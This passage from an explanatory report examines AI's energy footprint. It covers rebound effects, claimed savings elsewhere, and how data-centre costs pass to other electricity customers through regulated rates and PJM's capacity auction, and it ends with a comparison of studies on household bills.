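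These elasticities are for single models, and customers could easily switch to them from other models. OpenRouter reports that about three-quarters of the market share Terra and Luna gained came from OpenAI's competitors. That figure doesn't show how much of the use was new, because a model can gain share while its rivals sell as many tokens as before. Most of the large rivals sold more tokens during the discount.

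The same figures imply that total tokens on OpenRouter grew by about a quarter at most, because Terra and Luna's share rose about 11-fold, from 0.7% to 7.8%, while their tokens grew no more than 13.8-fold. Some of that overall growth may have come from developers who normally buy directly from OpenAI but moved to OpenRouter for the discount.

Daily use of Terra and Luna averaged 38% more in the six days after the half-price offer ended than during it. This increase is harder to explain by price, because both models had become more expensive again, although OpenAI's lower list prices remained. Only 32% of the customers who had tried them were still using them, so a smaller number of large customers must have been increasing their use quickly. They may have tested the models at the lower price and then put them to regular use, which would be a delayed effect of the discount, or their use may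 have been growing anyway.

Elasticity estimates based on token prices miss most AI users, because an efficiency gain doesn't change what they pay. Free users still pay nothing, and subscribers still pay the same monthly fee. The provider decides whether to turn the saving into more use by raising their limits or supplying a better model. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats with a small model. If cheaper computing made that possible, the extra chats are a rebound that no study of token prices would detect.

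A chip shortage can also cause a rebound. When demand exceeds what a provider can supply, as it did at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, the provider uses chips freed by more efficient software for other requests or research, so the data centre draws about as much power as before. Efficiency then saves electricity only if the provider later builds less as a result.

### The dispute over the Jevons paradox

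Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that efficiency alone won't reduce AI's environmental harm. They describe a direct rebound, in which people use more AI because it is cheaper, and an indirect one, in which AI leads people to buy more of other things. Someone might replace a working phone, for instance, because new AI features need a recent model. They also describe economy-wide effects, which occur when a widely useful technology changes what whole industries produce.

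The main evidence offered for a direct rebound is that use grew while efficiency improved. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though its chips had become more efficient. Data centres used more electricity even as their average PUE fell. These facts show that efficiency gains don't automatically reduce total use, but they don't show that the gains caused the growth. Chip sales would probably have risen after ChatGPT's launch even if chips had stopped improving.

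Other researchers argue for rebound more confidently. *Expert Assessment* (2025) calls it "one of the most empirically supported mechanisms" by which AI could cause environmental harm. That may be fair for energy use in general, but Demirer and colleagues' results give it little support for AI, at least in the short run. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) correctly says that a direct rebound requires both an efficiency gain and demand that responds to price. It predicts that longer reasoning and wider use would absorb even a 10-fold gain in hardware efficiency and a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency. Reasoning models do show that longer answers can use up savings, but the paper assumes strong demand instead of measuring it.

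Luccioni and colleagues also address several opposing arguments, including one from the computer scientist David Patterson, who predicted with colleagues in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training would "plateau, then shrink" as models, chips and data centres improved. Epoch AI's estimates of the electricity used for training suggest that the footprint has grown so far, because only an implausibly large fall in emissions per kilowatt-hour could have offset the increase in electricity use since GPT-3.

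Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who study the energy use of computing, object that forecasts of runaway electricity use during the dot-com boom were wrong because forecasters had poor data and underestimated efficiency gains. Oviedo and colleagues likewise expect efficiency to keep AI's energy demand manageable, as it did when the internet and cloud computing expanded. Luccioni and colleagues accept this history and agree that companies should publish better data, but reply that AI may not follow the same path.

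Luccioni and colleagues cite a forecast that looks too high so far, which supports Koomey and Masanet. They report that data centres used 2% of the world's electricity and that the IEA expected the amount to more than double by 2026. The IEA's more recent estimate for 2025 is 1.5%. The 2% figure also included cryptocurrency mining, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but data centres' electricity use didn't come close to doubling by 2025. However, OpenAI's power capacity tripled twice in two years, and efficiency gains would have to be far larger than they have been to offset growth at that rate.

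Daniel Castro, a technology-policy analyst, objects to treating AI as a special case. He argues that electricity used for AI does no more harm than the same amount used to watch television or make popcorn, and that all these uses face the same market pressures. Luccioni and colleagues answer that governments may reasonably favour some uses over others when energy or emissions are limited. They also think AI is more likely than a television to change the rest of the economy. Castro's argument is weaker where users don't pay the full cost of their electricity and some of it falls on neighbours or other ratepayers.

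In *Jevons' Paradox*, Masley questions the assumption that a rebound is bad. He gives the example of fuel-efficient cars, which could raise total emissions by making cars affordable to many more people, but would also give those people something they wanted. Similarly, if a cheaper AI model lets ten times as many people get help with a task, counting only the extra electricity leaves out the help they get. Whether the extra use is worthwhile depends on how useful the extra answers are and how much they burden everyone else, and measuring a rebound shows neither.

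### Energy saved elsewhere

AI could also reduce energy use outside data centres. Ostrovsky cites more efficient heating, cooling and power grids, but notes that many of these savings would come from older kinds of machine learning rather than from large language models. Counting every saving from AI against the electricity used by chatbots therefore overstates how much generative AI saves. Language models might contribute more by speeding up scientific research.

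Some of the savings from older systems have been quantified. Luccioni and colleagues cite a study of Google Maps users which found that AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4%. The data came from Google, and the figure covers only the journeys people made, so it doesn't show whether easier driving led them to make more. Other work that Luccioni and colleagues cite suggests that automating household and office tasks increases resource use overall, depending partly on what people do with the time they save. They describe wider claims about AI's climate benefits as largely hypothetical.

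Technology companies also help to finance renewable power. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google signed almost 30% of the world's corporate power purchase agreements in 2020, according to Luccioni and colleagues. These agreements are long-term contracts to buy electricity, and they make it less risky to build wind and solar farms. But a contract adds clean power only if the farm would not have been built without it, which is hard to prove. Even then, the companies' new data centres may use all of the extra electricity.

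AI can increase emissions elsewhere too. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) argues that AI lowers the cost of extracting oil and gas, which could increase demand for them and slow the move to cleaner energy. It makes a similar argument about deep-sea mining. Luccioni and colleagues describe a deal in which Microsoft agreed to supply AI that would help ExxonMobil produce 50,000 more barrels of oil a day. A group of Microsoft employees estimated that the deal could add several times as much carbon to the air as Microsoft planned to remove that year. Their estimate is also uncertain, because other producers might have supplied some of that oil without the deal.

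A few successful applications in heating, industry or power grids could plausibly save enough electricity to offset AI's own use. AI-focused data centres used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, on the IEA's figures, so AI would have had to cut use elsewhere by about that much. By 2030 it would need to save 465 terawatt-hours a year, or about 1.4% of the world's 2025 electricity use. However, researchers would have to subtract any extra consumption that AI causes from the savings, and none of these studies has calculated the net saving.

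## How a data centre's power costs reach other customers' bills

Other customers can end up paying part of a data centre's power costs through the regulated rates they share with it. In much of the United States, data centres also compete with other customers in wholesale power markets, where extra demand raises the price for every buyer.

### How regulators set a rate

Many Americans buy electricity from a for-profit utility with a local monopoly, and a state commission approves its prices. The commission first adds up the costs the utility may recover, which are running costs, such as wages and fuel, plus a return on the money the utility has invested in lines, plants and other equipment. It then divides the total among groups of customers, typically households, businesses and industry, in a step called cost allocation. Each group's average rate is its share of the total divided by the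 amount of electricity it is expected to buy.

A utility earns its profit on what it invests, so it earns more by building more. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a Harvard study of data-centre rates, argues that this gives utilities a reason to attract data centres even if other customers pay some of the cost.

In principle, each group of customers pays the costs it causes. Households usually pay the highest rates because a utility needs a lot of local wiring to reach many small users, while a factory takes large amounts of power from one high-voltage line. But most of the system serves everyone, and there is no agreed way to divide its cost. Martin and Peskoe quote a pioneer of utility economics on the "notorious disagreements among the experts" over how to do it. The utility also supplies the accounts and engineering studies that the commission relies on,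 which other parties have trouble checking.

### The same data centre can raise or lower rates

Suppose a utility has $1,000 million of allowed costs a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours. Its average rate is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then opens and buys another 2 terawatt-hours:

| | Allowed costs | Sales | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1,000 million | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents |
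| Data centre adds $100 million of cost | $1,100 million | 12 TWh | 9.2 cents |
| Data centre adds $300 million of cost | $1,300 million | 12 TWh | 10.8 cents |

A home that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year pays about $88 less with the first data centre and about $88 more with the second. The break-even cost is $200 million, the old rate multiplied by the new sales. Costs are more likely to stay below that where the grid has spare capacity.

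The table assumes that everyone pays the same average rate, but in practice the result also depends on how costs are divided among customers. If the data centre runs steadily all year, it draws about 228 megawatts. The other customers draw about 1,140 megawatts on average. If that average is 53% of their peak, as it is for the American grid as a whole, they need about 2,150 megawatts in the busiest hour. The data centre therefore uses 17% of the energy but accounts for less than 10% of the peak.

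In the expensive case, the data centre pays $217 million of the $1,300 million if costs are split by energy use. If they are split by peak demand, it pays only about $125 million, and everyone else's rate rises to 11.8 cents. In practice, commissions tend to mix the two methods, since fuel costs depend on energy use and the cost of lines depends more on the peak. The choice of method can matter as much to a household as the data centre's actual costs.

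### Lines and substations

The cost of the equipment that connects a data centre to the grid is the easiest to assign, because nobody else needs that equipment, but other customers sometimes pay for it. In July 2024, Virginia's largest utility asked the state's utility commission to approve a $23 million project for a new data centre. The commission's staff found that without the data centre, the project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed at this time". Martin and Peskoe report that under the existing rates, households would pay about half the cost and other existing customers the rest.

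The cost of upgrades deeper in the network is harder to assign to a single customer. In a contract that federal regulators approved in December 2024, a data centre agreed to pay for its own connection, but the utility, AES, planned to recover the cost of strengthening the existing network through the transmission rates that all its customers pay.

These costs can also reach customers in other states. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. In December 2023 it approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing the retirement of power plants and "unprecedented data center load growth", mostly in Virginia. It divided half the cost among its member utilities according to their share of regional demand, and the other half according to a computer simulation of who would benefit. PJM assigned Virginia's utilities about half of the total cost and Maryland's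 about a tenth.

State commissions then divided each utility's share among its customers. In Maryland, households pay an average of 66% of transmission costs, so their part of the $5 billion is roughly $330 million, spread over many years. These households did not cause the growth in Virginia. Martin and Peskoe acknowledge that they may still benefit, because new lines make the whole network more reliable and can carry cheaper power. But the two argue that PJM designed this formula for lines that serve the public broadly, and that it works badly when a few companies create the need.

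Federal and state regulators each oversee only one stage of this process. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees how PJM divides costs among utilities, and states must let utilities recover the costs assigned to them. A state can direct more of those costs to data centres, but Martin and Peskoe find that commissions rarely change their formulas to do so. Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, cites consumer advocates from five states who say that FERC's 2026 order to PJM on large customers did not settle who pays for network upgrades.

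### Confidential contracts

Most customers pay a published rate, but a very large customer can often negotiate its own. If the contract price doesn't cover the cost of serving that customer, the utility can ask to recover the difference from its other customers the next time it sets rates.

A data centre's low rate is a subsidy only if the data centre pays less than the cost it adds. If the data centre in the example negotiates 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, it pays $140 million a year. Other customers' rate falls to 9.6 cents if it adds $100 million of cost, but rises to 11.6 cents if it adds $300 million. Outsiders need to know both the price and the added cost to tell whether there is a subsidy, but utilities usually ask commissions to keep the contracts confidential.

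Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on special contracts with data centres. Commissions often approved them in short orders with little analysis. Few outside parties took part, partly because of secrecy and partly because a single contract has only an indirect effect on other customers' bills. Some states require little scrutiny. Kansas lets its commission approve a special rate for the sake of jobs and tax revenue, and a Mississippi law removed the commission's power to review contracts between utilities and data centres.

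The study's clearest example of a hidden transfer involves Duke Energy and one of its larger customers, which was not a data centre. Duke offered the customer a new contract worth a $325 million discount to keep a rival power company from winning the business. Internal documents, which became public only because the rival sued, showed a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers.

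That case shows that utilities have the motive and the means, but not how often they do this for data centres. The 40 proceedings can't show that either, because the numbers are secret. Martin and Peskoe concede that a utility could instead overcharge a wealthy data-centre company and use the money to lower other customers' rates. They think this is unlikely, because a company facing a high price can build somewhere else.

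### Building for customers who never arrive

A utility has to start building years before a data centre reaches full power. Suppose that of the $300 million a year in the expensive example, $200 million pays for new lines and plants and the rest for fuel and other running costs. If the data centre never opens, the utility avoids the running costs but still has to recover the $200 million a year from its original 10 terawatt-hours of sales. The average rate rises to 12 cents, so other customers pay more than if the data centre had opened.

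The risk is considerable because forecasts of data-centre demand are poor. A developer in a hurry may apply to several utilities for the same project, and each may count it in its forecast. Utilities also have a reason to be optimistic, since promises of growth attract investors. Oncor, a Texas utility, announced 82 gigawatts of potential data-centre demand, about as much as the peak demand of the entire Texas power market in 2024.

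A utility can protect its customers by requiring data centres to commit to paying for a minimum amount of power, but that protection may not extend beyond its territory. When American Electric Power (AEP) proposed such a rule in Ohio, neighbouring utilities pointed out that PJM, the regional grid operator, divides half the cost of regional lines according to each utility's share of demand. AEP's share rises if its data centres open, but if they never do, its share stays the same and its neighbours pay part of the cost of lines built for those data centres.

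### How PJM's capacity auction works

Wholesale prices spread costs most widely, because they affect even buyers who don't share a utility with a data centre. A data centre adds to the demand for energy in every hour it runs. If it contracts with an existing power plant next door, other buyers lose that plant's output and have to bid for what remains.

The best-documented effect is on capacity. Besides selling energy, power plants in PJM earn money for promising to be available when demand peaks. These payments are meant to keep plants open, and to attract new ones, when energy sales alone wouldn't cover their costs. PJM sets the price in an auction:

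1. PJM forecasts the highest demand in the delivery year, which begins in June. For 2028/29, the forecast was about 166,000 megawatts, judging by PJM's published target.
2. It adds a reserve of plants, currently 20%, so that a shortage should occur on no more than about one day in ten years.
3. It credits each plant with the capacity it can be relied on to provide when the grid is under strain. A solar farm, for example, counts for much less than its maximum output.
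4. Plant owners offer this capacity at a price. Customers can also offer to cut their use on request.
5. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and compares the total with a demand curve, which sets a higher price when capacity is scarce.
6. The price at which supply meets the curve goes to every accepted plant, even if its owner offered to take less.
7. Companies that supply electricity to homes and businesses pay for the capacity, broadly in line with their customers' share of peak demand, and include it in their prices.

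PJM normally holds the auction three years ahead. The latest took place in the summer of 2026, about 23 months before the delivery year.

### The price since 2024

Prices are in dollars per megawatt per day and come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The table converts them into a yearly cost for a home that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand. For the first row, this is $28.92 × 0.003 megawatts × 365 days, or about $32.

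| Delivery year | Price | Price without the cap (PJM's estimate) | Total, billion dollars | Home with a 3 kW share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | 2.2 | $32 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | 14.7 | $296 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 16.1 | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 16.4 | $365 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 16.4 | $356 |

The home's yearly cost rises by $324, or $27 a month, between the first and last rows. This estimate leaves out PJM's adjustments for reserves and assumes the supplier passes on the full auction price. Many customers pay less because their utility owns power plants or has long-term contracts, so PJM warns that $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers.

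New Jersey's customers have little such protection. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the state's utility regulator, describes them as "fully exposed" to PJM's markets. Their average bills rose by roughly 17 to 20% in 2025, partly because of capacity prices.

A data centre can reduce its capacity charge by using less power during the hours of peak demand that determine the charge. A 100-megawatt site that drops to 60 megawatts in those hours saves about $4.7 million a year at the latest price. Other customers pay more at first, because PJM has already bought the capacity. They may gain later, since a lower peak means PJM needs to buy less.

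### Why the price rose so far

Demand has grown in a market with almost no spare capacity. Plant owners offered 139,595 megawatts in the latest auction, and PJM accepted 138,318, or 99%, but still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its target, with a reserve of 14.7% instead of 20%. When nearly every plant has already been accepted, there is no slightly more expensive one to meet extra demand, so the price climbs steeply.

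Factors other than data centres also contribute to the shortfall. PJM blamed a similar one in the previous auction on both data-centre growth and supply-chain delays. Lahvis and colleagues also cite slow permitting, the higher cost of new gas plants and investors' doubts about whether the demand will last, but they still consider data centres the main cause of the current shortage risk.

PJM also changed how much capacity it credits to power plants, just as the price jumped. From 2025/26, most plants count for less, which partly explains why the capacity on offer fell from about 149,000 to 136,000 megawatts. PJM restated its target on the same basis, so the change tightened the market by less than the drop in capacity on offer.

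Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put most of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, written for SemiAnalysis, they estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They rebuilt the model to get this figure but shared their method only with subscribers, so the estimate is hard to check.

Their argument doesn't rule out a large effect from data centres. When supply is this tight, fewer data centres would have meant a lower price, and a better model might have too. Each estimate shows the effect of removing one cause while the other stays in place, so the two overlap, and adding them would count some money twice.

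### What the price cap saved

The last three auctions had a maximum and a minimum price, which resulted from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. For 2028/29 the limits were $325 and $175, and the price reached the maximum.

PJM reran that auction with the same offers and no limits. The price was $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in the zone of ComEd, the Chicago area's utility. The total would have been $29.7 billion, or $13.3 billion more than customers will pay. The home in the table would have paid about $607, or $850 in ComEd's zone. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that the cap saved another $13.1 billion over the two earlier auctions, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication.

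The extra $13.3 billion would have bought PJM only 77 more megawatts, because owners had hardly any more capacity to offer. PJM argues that a cap can discourage investment. Rerunning the auction with the same offers can't test that, because higher prices might have kept more old plants open or persuaded someone to build new ones. But Lahvis and colleagues doubt that one year of high prices is enough to get new plants built, given the delays and the uncertainty about future demand.

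### The market monitor's $29.4 billion

The monitor, a company called Monitoring Analytics, has estimated how much of the bill comes from data centres. It compares the total from the actual auction with what the total would have been if PJM's forecast of peak demand had included no data centres, existing or expected, and attributes the difference to data centres.

According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), data centres added $6.3 billion to customers' costs for 2028/29, out of a total of $16.4 billion. Over the last four auctions they added $29.4 billion, or 46% of a total that Utility Dive gives as $63.6 billion. Without data centres, customers would have paid $34.2 billion, so on this estimate they raised the cost by 86%.

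The share attributed to data centres was only 38% in the latest auction, even though their forecast demand had grown from 7,927 megawatts in the 2025/26 auction to 21,470. This is largely because the price is capped. Once it reaches the cap, further demand can't raise it and instead leaves the region shorter of capacity. Without the cap, data centres would have added almost $20 billion, according to a rough estimate that subtracts the monitor's $10.1 billion total without data centres from PJM's $29.7 billion total without a cap. Customers avoided that bill but face a higher risk of blackouts.

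The comparison is a sound way to measure how much a block of demand affects the price, but removing any other block of 21,470 megawatts, such as air conditioners, would also have lowered the price. The reason to single out data centres is that they account for most of the recent growth in demand. That reason is weaker for older data centres, which the monitor also removes and many of which have nothing to do with generative AI.

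It is also hard to know what plant owners would have done if there had been no data centres. Capacity prices had been low for years before 2025/26. If they had stayed low, more old plants might have closed, which would have pushed the price back up. In that case, the monitor's figure is too high.

### Who pays it and who receives it

Data centres pay capacity charges too, so other customers don't bear all of the $29.4 billion, although news reports often treat it as a sum that households have paid on behalf of technology companies. Data centres make up about 13% of peak demand in the 2028/29 forecast. If they pay in that proportion, they will cover around $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion and leave $14.3 billion to other customers, who would have paid $10.1 billion without data centres. The extra cost to other customers is then about $4.2 billion, or two-thirds of the monitor's $6.3 billion.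 It is higher if some of the expected data centres don't open, or if they cut their use at the peak.

"Everyone else" includes shops, factories and offices as well as homes. Much of the $63.6 billion isn't due yet, since just over half is for delivery years that begin in June 2027 or later.

The payments go to the owners of power plants, most of which already existed. New plants and upgrades supplied 525 megawatts in the latest auction and will earn about $62 million in 2028/29, or 0.4% of the total. The rest goes to older plants, many of which would have run for lower payments. For them, the higher price is mostly a transfer from customers to owners, although it may keep open some plants that would have closed without it. If a regulated utility owns the plants and credits the income to its customers, much of the money returns to the people who paid it.

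But the estimate is also too narrow, because it covers only capacity. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, says data centres have raised energy and transmission prices as well. He doesn't give a figure for this, but those markets are large. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Energy accounted for $23.47 of the increase and capacity for $13.22. High energy prices in January, which averaged $155 per megawatt-hour, contributed a lot to the increase.

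Monitoring Analytics calculates that wholesale power would have cost $103.40 per megawatt-hour in those six months without data centres' effect on capacity. That is about $11, or just under a tenth, less than the actual price. With July included, the difference was $10.48, according to Utility Dive (2026). At these rates, a home that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year would pay roughly $110 to $117 more a year if its supplier passed on the average cost. Its whole bill would rise by a smaller percentage than the wholesale price, because the bill also includes local wires and other charges.

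### Paying for a forecast

PJM buys capacity before the delivery year, so customers can pay for capacity to serve data centres that haven't been built yet. Utility Dive reports that the monitor earlier linked $6.2 billion of capacity charges to such data centres.

PJM has also been planning an extra purchase, called a backstop, to fill the gap that its auctions left, with an initial target of about 6,800 megawatts. Maryland's consumer advocate warned that the plan could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs, according to Azhar (2026), in *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*. PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts, as reported by Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*. In September, FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns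 about who would pay (Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*), and PJM postponed the purchase.

By November, PJM seemed to need a much smaller backstop purchase. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that utilities had lowered their demand forecasts for large customers, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts. The backstop covers only the gap between demand and supply, so a modest drop in forecast demand can remove most of the need for it. If PJM had bought the full amount in September, customers might have had to pay for plants they didn't need.

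The next regular auction, due on December 9, 2026, faces the same uncertainty. In November the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay it until the forecast no longer included data centres (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). They said that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. Advocates from Maryland and four other states then took the request to FERC (Focal News, 2026, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*). PJM wants to proceed, arguing that a delay would be disruptive and that price caps already protect customers. The caps limit the price of each megawatt, but PJM could still buy capacity for data centres that never open.

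## What studies of electricity bills have found

The main national estimates of how data centres affected American electricity rates up to 2024 range from a fall of 6% to a rise of nearly 3%. They use data from before June 2025, when PJM's high capacity prices first took effect, so they can't confirm or refute the market monitor's estimate of what data centres cost PJM's customers.

### What else has raised bills

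The average US electricity price rose 23% between 2019 and 2024, roughly in line with inflation (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*). In 2025 household prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation, according to Columbia University's survey of earlier research, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026). After inflation, the average price for all customers in 2025 was still only 3% higher than in 2019, and 6% lower than in 2010, according to Utility Dive's report on a data update by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

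Between 2019 and 2025, electricity prices adjusted for inflation rose by more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in California and by more than 2 cents in New York, New Jersey and Maryland, but fell in 23 states.

Much of the increase pays for replacing and strengthening the grid. Utilities' yearly investment in local poles and wires grew 160% between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion, mostly to replace old equipment and protect the grid from extreme weather. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that 70% of the country's power transformers are at least 25 years old.

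Wiser and colleagues estimated or collected figures for several other causes:

| Cause | Where and when | Added to price (cents per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire costs | California's three large utilities, 2024 | About 4 |
| Hurricane repairs | Households at three Florida utilities, for 12 to 18 months after the 2024 storms | 1.2 to 3.2 |
| Natural gas prices | The ten states most exposed to them, 2021–2023 | 0.9 |
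| Renewable-energy mandates | States that needed new supply to comply, 2019–2024 | 0.4 |
| Rooftop solar | For each 5 percentage points of growth in its share of sales, 2019–2024 | 1.1 |

Rooftop solar can raise other customers' rates because its owners buy less from the grid, so the utility has to spread its fixed costs over fewer kilowatt-hours. States with a lot of new rooftop solar tend to have renewable mandates, so the last two estimates are hard to separate.

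### How more demand can lower rates

New demand affects rates in two opposite ways. Suppose customers pay 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, 5 cents for generating electricity and 8 cents for fixed costs such as lines. Demand then grows by 10%, and the grid has to run more expensive plants, which raises the generation cost to 5.5 cents. If the existing lines can carry the extra power, the same fixed costs are spread over 10% more sales and fall to 7.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the total drops to 12.8 cents. If the utility has to expand its lines and other equipment at the same cost per kilowatt-hour as before, fixed costs stay at 8 cents and the total rises to 13.5 cents.

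Demand that lasts for years can also lead companies to build new plants. If these produce power more cheaply than the old ones, the generating cost may come back down.

In a study funded by the US Department of Energy, Wiser and colleagues looked for the net effect on average electricity prices in the 48 contiguous states. They compared price changes with changes in electricity sales and seven other factors, including gas prices and rooftop solar. Between 2019 and 2024, a 10% increase in sales was associated with a price decrease of 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

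A home that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year would save $63 if it received that full reduction, but households probably received less. When Wiser and colleagues looked at household prices alone, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They explain that commercial customers led the growth in demand and that regulators' methods of dividing costs have tended to favour large customers. The study also measures all growth in demand, so it can't isolate the effect of data centres.

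### EPRI's estimate of a 6% fall

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) uses state data from 2015 to 2024 to estimate that data-centre growth lowered the average household's electricity rate by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the energy news site Latitude Media describes as utility-owned, published the study.

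Companies choose where to build data centres, which can bias any study of this kind. If they pick states where they expect power to stay cheap, data centres will appear to lower prices even if they have no effect. Data centres could also appear to raise prices, because companies may prefer utilities that can connect them quickly, and the equipment that makes this possible may be expensive.

Watten and colleagues therefore used what economists call an instrumental variable, in this case something that attracts data centres but has no other influence on electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan assigned to each state. Fibre-optic cables usually follow these highways, and data centres need fast connections. The plan could also have affected electricity prices by changing a state's population or economy, so the study controls for both.

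The result works roughly like this:

percentage change in price = −3.5 × natural logarithm of (new capacity ÷ old capacity)

Under this formula, doubling data-centre capacity lowers household rates by about 2.4%, but Watten and colleagues describe the effect as 3.5%. Their 6% figure is for a rise of 1.6 in the logarithm of capacity, which is roughly fivefold growth, but they describe it as growth of 160%.

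The estimate is uncertain. For fivefold growth, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2% to a fall of about 18%. When Watten and colleagues used only data from 2019 to 2024, the effect was half as large, which would make the fall closer to 3%. Ordinary regressions that did not use the highway plan gave results near zero, as did a test of whether prices changed in the same year as data-centre capacity. Watten and colleagues take this to mean that the benefit takes time to appear, but it could also mean there is little benefit.

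California, Florida, New York and Texas also contribute almost nothing to the estimate, even though Texas has more data centres than any state except Virginia. Because the highway plan never changes, the study compares states within the same region. It treats each of these four as its own region, which leaves no other states to compare them with. A state with many miles of highway per person is also probably large and thinly settled, which may affect its electricity costs in ways the study doesn't control for.

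The study is fairly good evidence that data centres did not cause a large national rise in household electricity rates before 2025, but weaker evidence that they lowered those rates.

### Studies that found higher rates

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an MIT research centre, reaches the opposite conclusion for 2010 to 2024. It links the arrival of data centres to individual utilities' prices and investments, and finds that a data centre's arrival raised average rates by 2.7% and household rates by 2.1%.

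The increase averaged 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, which earn a return on what they build. It was also larger in states where power plants compete to sell electricity, and smaller where the new demand made fuller use of existing equipment. This pattern fits how utilities recover their costs. Comparing utilities is better than comparing states because regulators set rates for each utility separately.

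A working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Data centers are good* (2026), also found that data-centre growth raised electricity prices in the surrounding area, along with employment and house prices. To account for companies choosing where to build, the study relied partly on how far areas were from long-distance fibre-optic hubs. EPRI's study uses fibre in a similar way, yet the two disagree on the direction of the effect. One possible reason is that a state average can hide an increase near the data centres. The working paper covers American counties from 1995 to 2020, according to Altiorem's *Data centers and local economies in the age of AI*, so its data predate today's generative AI services.

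These studies don't show conclusively whether data centres raised or lowered the average household's electricity rate before 2025. Either way, the effect was small compared with the 33% rise in household electricity prices between 2019 and 2025, not adjusted for inflation. Even a small change matters to some customers, because a third of households that earn less than $50,000 a year spend at least 5% of their income on electricity.

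### No subsidy doesn't mean no effect

The consulting firm E3 reviewed 11 studies and interviewed four experts for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group that paid for the report and reviewed it before publication. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that other customers had subsidised data centres in the past.

Some of that evidence is E3's own earlier work. A study for Virginia's legislature found no shift of costs onto households, and another found that Amazon's data centres paid their utilities an average of $3.4 million more per site than it cost to serve them. Beer and colleagues also cite a Georgia Tech paper that found that rates rose slightly on average in some counties after their first data centre opened. They acknowledge that few studies exist and that many show only correlation.

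A data centre can pay its full share of every cost and still make electricity more expensive for everyone else. If its demand raises the capacity price from $100 to $200, it pays the $200 without a subsidy, but every other buyer also pays twice as much for capacity as before.

E3's analysis of PJM attributes about half of the increase in the capacity price between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions to growing demand, mainly from data centres, and the rest to causes such as market rules and plant closures. For a home that accounts for 3 kilowatts of peak demand, the half due to demand is about $132 a year. This estimate is particularly credible because the industry paid for it.

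The Columbia review had support from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. It attributes rising prices to a mix of regional pressures rather than to demand alone, and warns that households could pay more of the cost if data centres open faster than utilities can build power plants and lines. Like E3's review, it mostly collects other people's findings, so it adds little independent evidence on the size of the effect.

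### The effect on wholesale energy prices

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates how much data centres raised the wholesale price of energy between 2021 and September 2025. It models the American power system hour by hour, always running the cheapest available plants first, then repeats the calculation without the data centres' demand.

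Data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6% on average. By late 2025 the increase was $0.50 to $2 per megawatt-hour, or about $5 to $21 a year for a home that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours. The range is wide because only the companies know how heavily they use their data centres.

The largest effect was in the region that includes northern Virginia, at about $5 per megawatt-hour in the middle scenarios, or more than 10%. In Texas the effect was under $1, probably because companies there had built many new power plants. The model holds the supply of other plants and the flow of power between regions fixed, so it can't show whether data centres led anyone to build cheaper plants.

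Kay and colleagues measure the higher cost of running power plants but leave out the fixed costs that data centres help to cover, so retail rates could fall even if their result is correct. Virginia's household rates rose about as fast as the national average between 2019 and 2024, even though data centres use more than a fifth of the state's electricity.

### Why the national and PJM findings can both be right

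The studies cover different periods and different parts of the bill:

| | Period | Places | What it compares | Costs included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser and colleagues | 2019–2024 | 48 states | Faster and slower growth in demand | All |
| Watten and colleagues | 2015–2024 | 48 states | More and fewer data centres in the same region | All |
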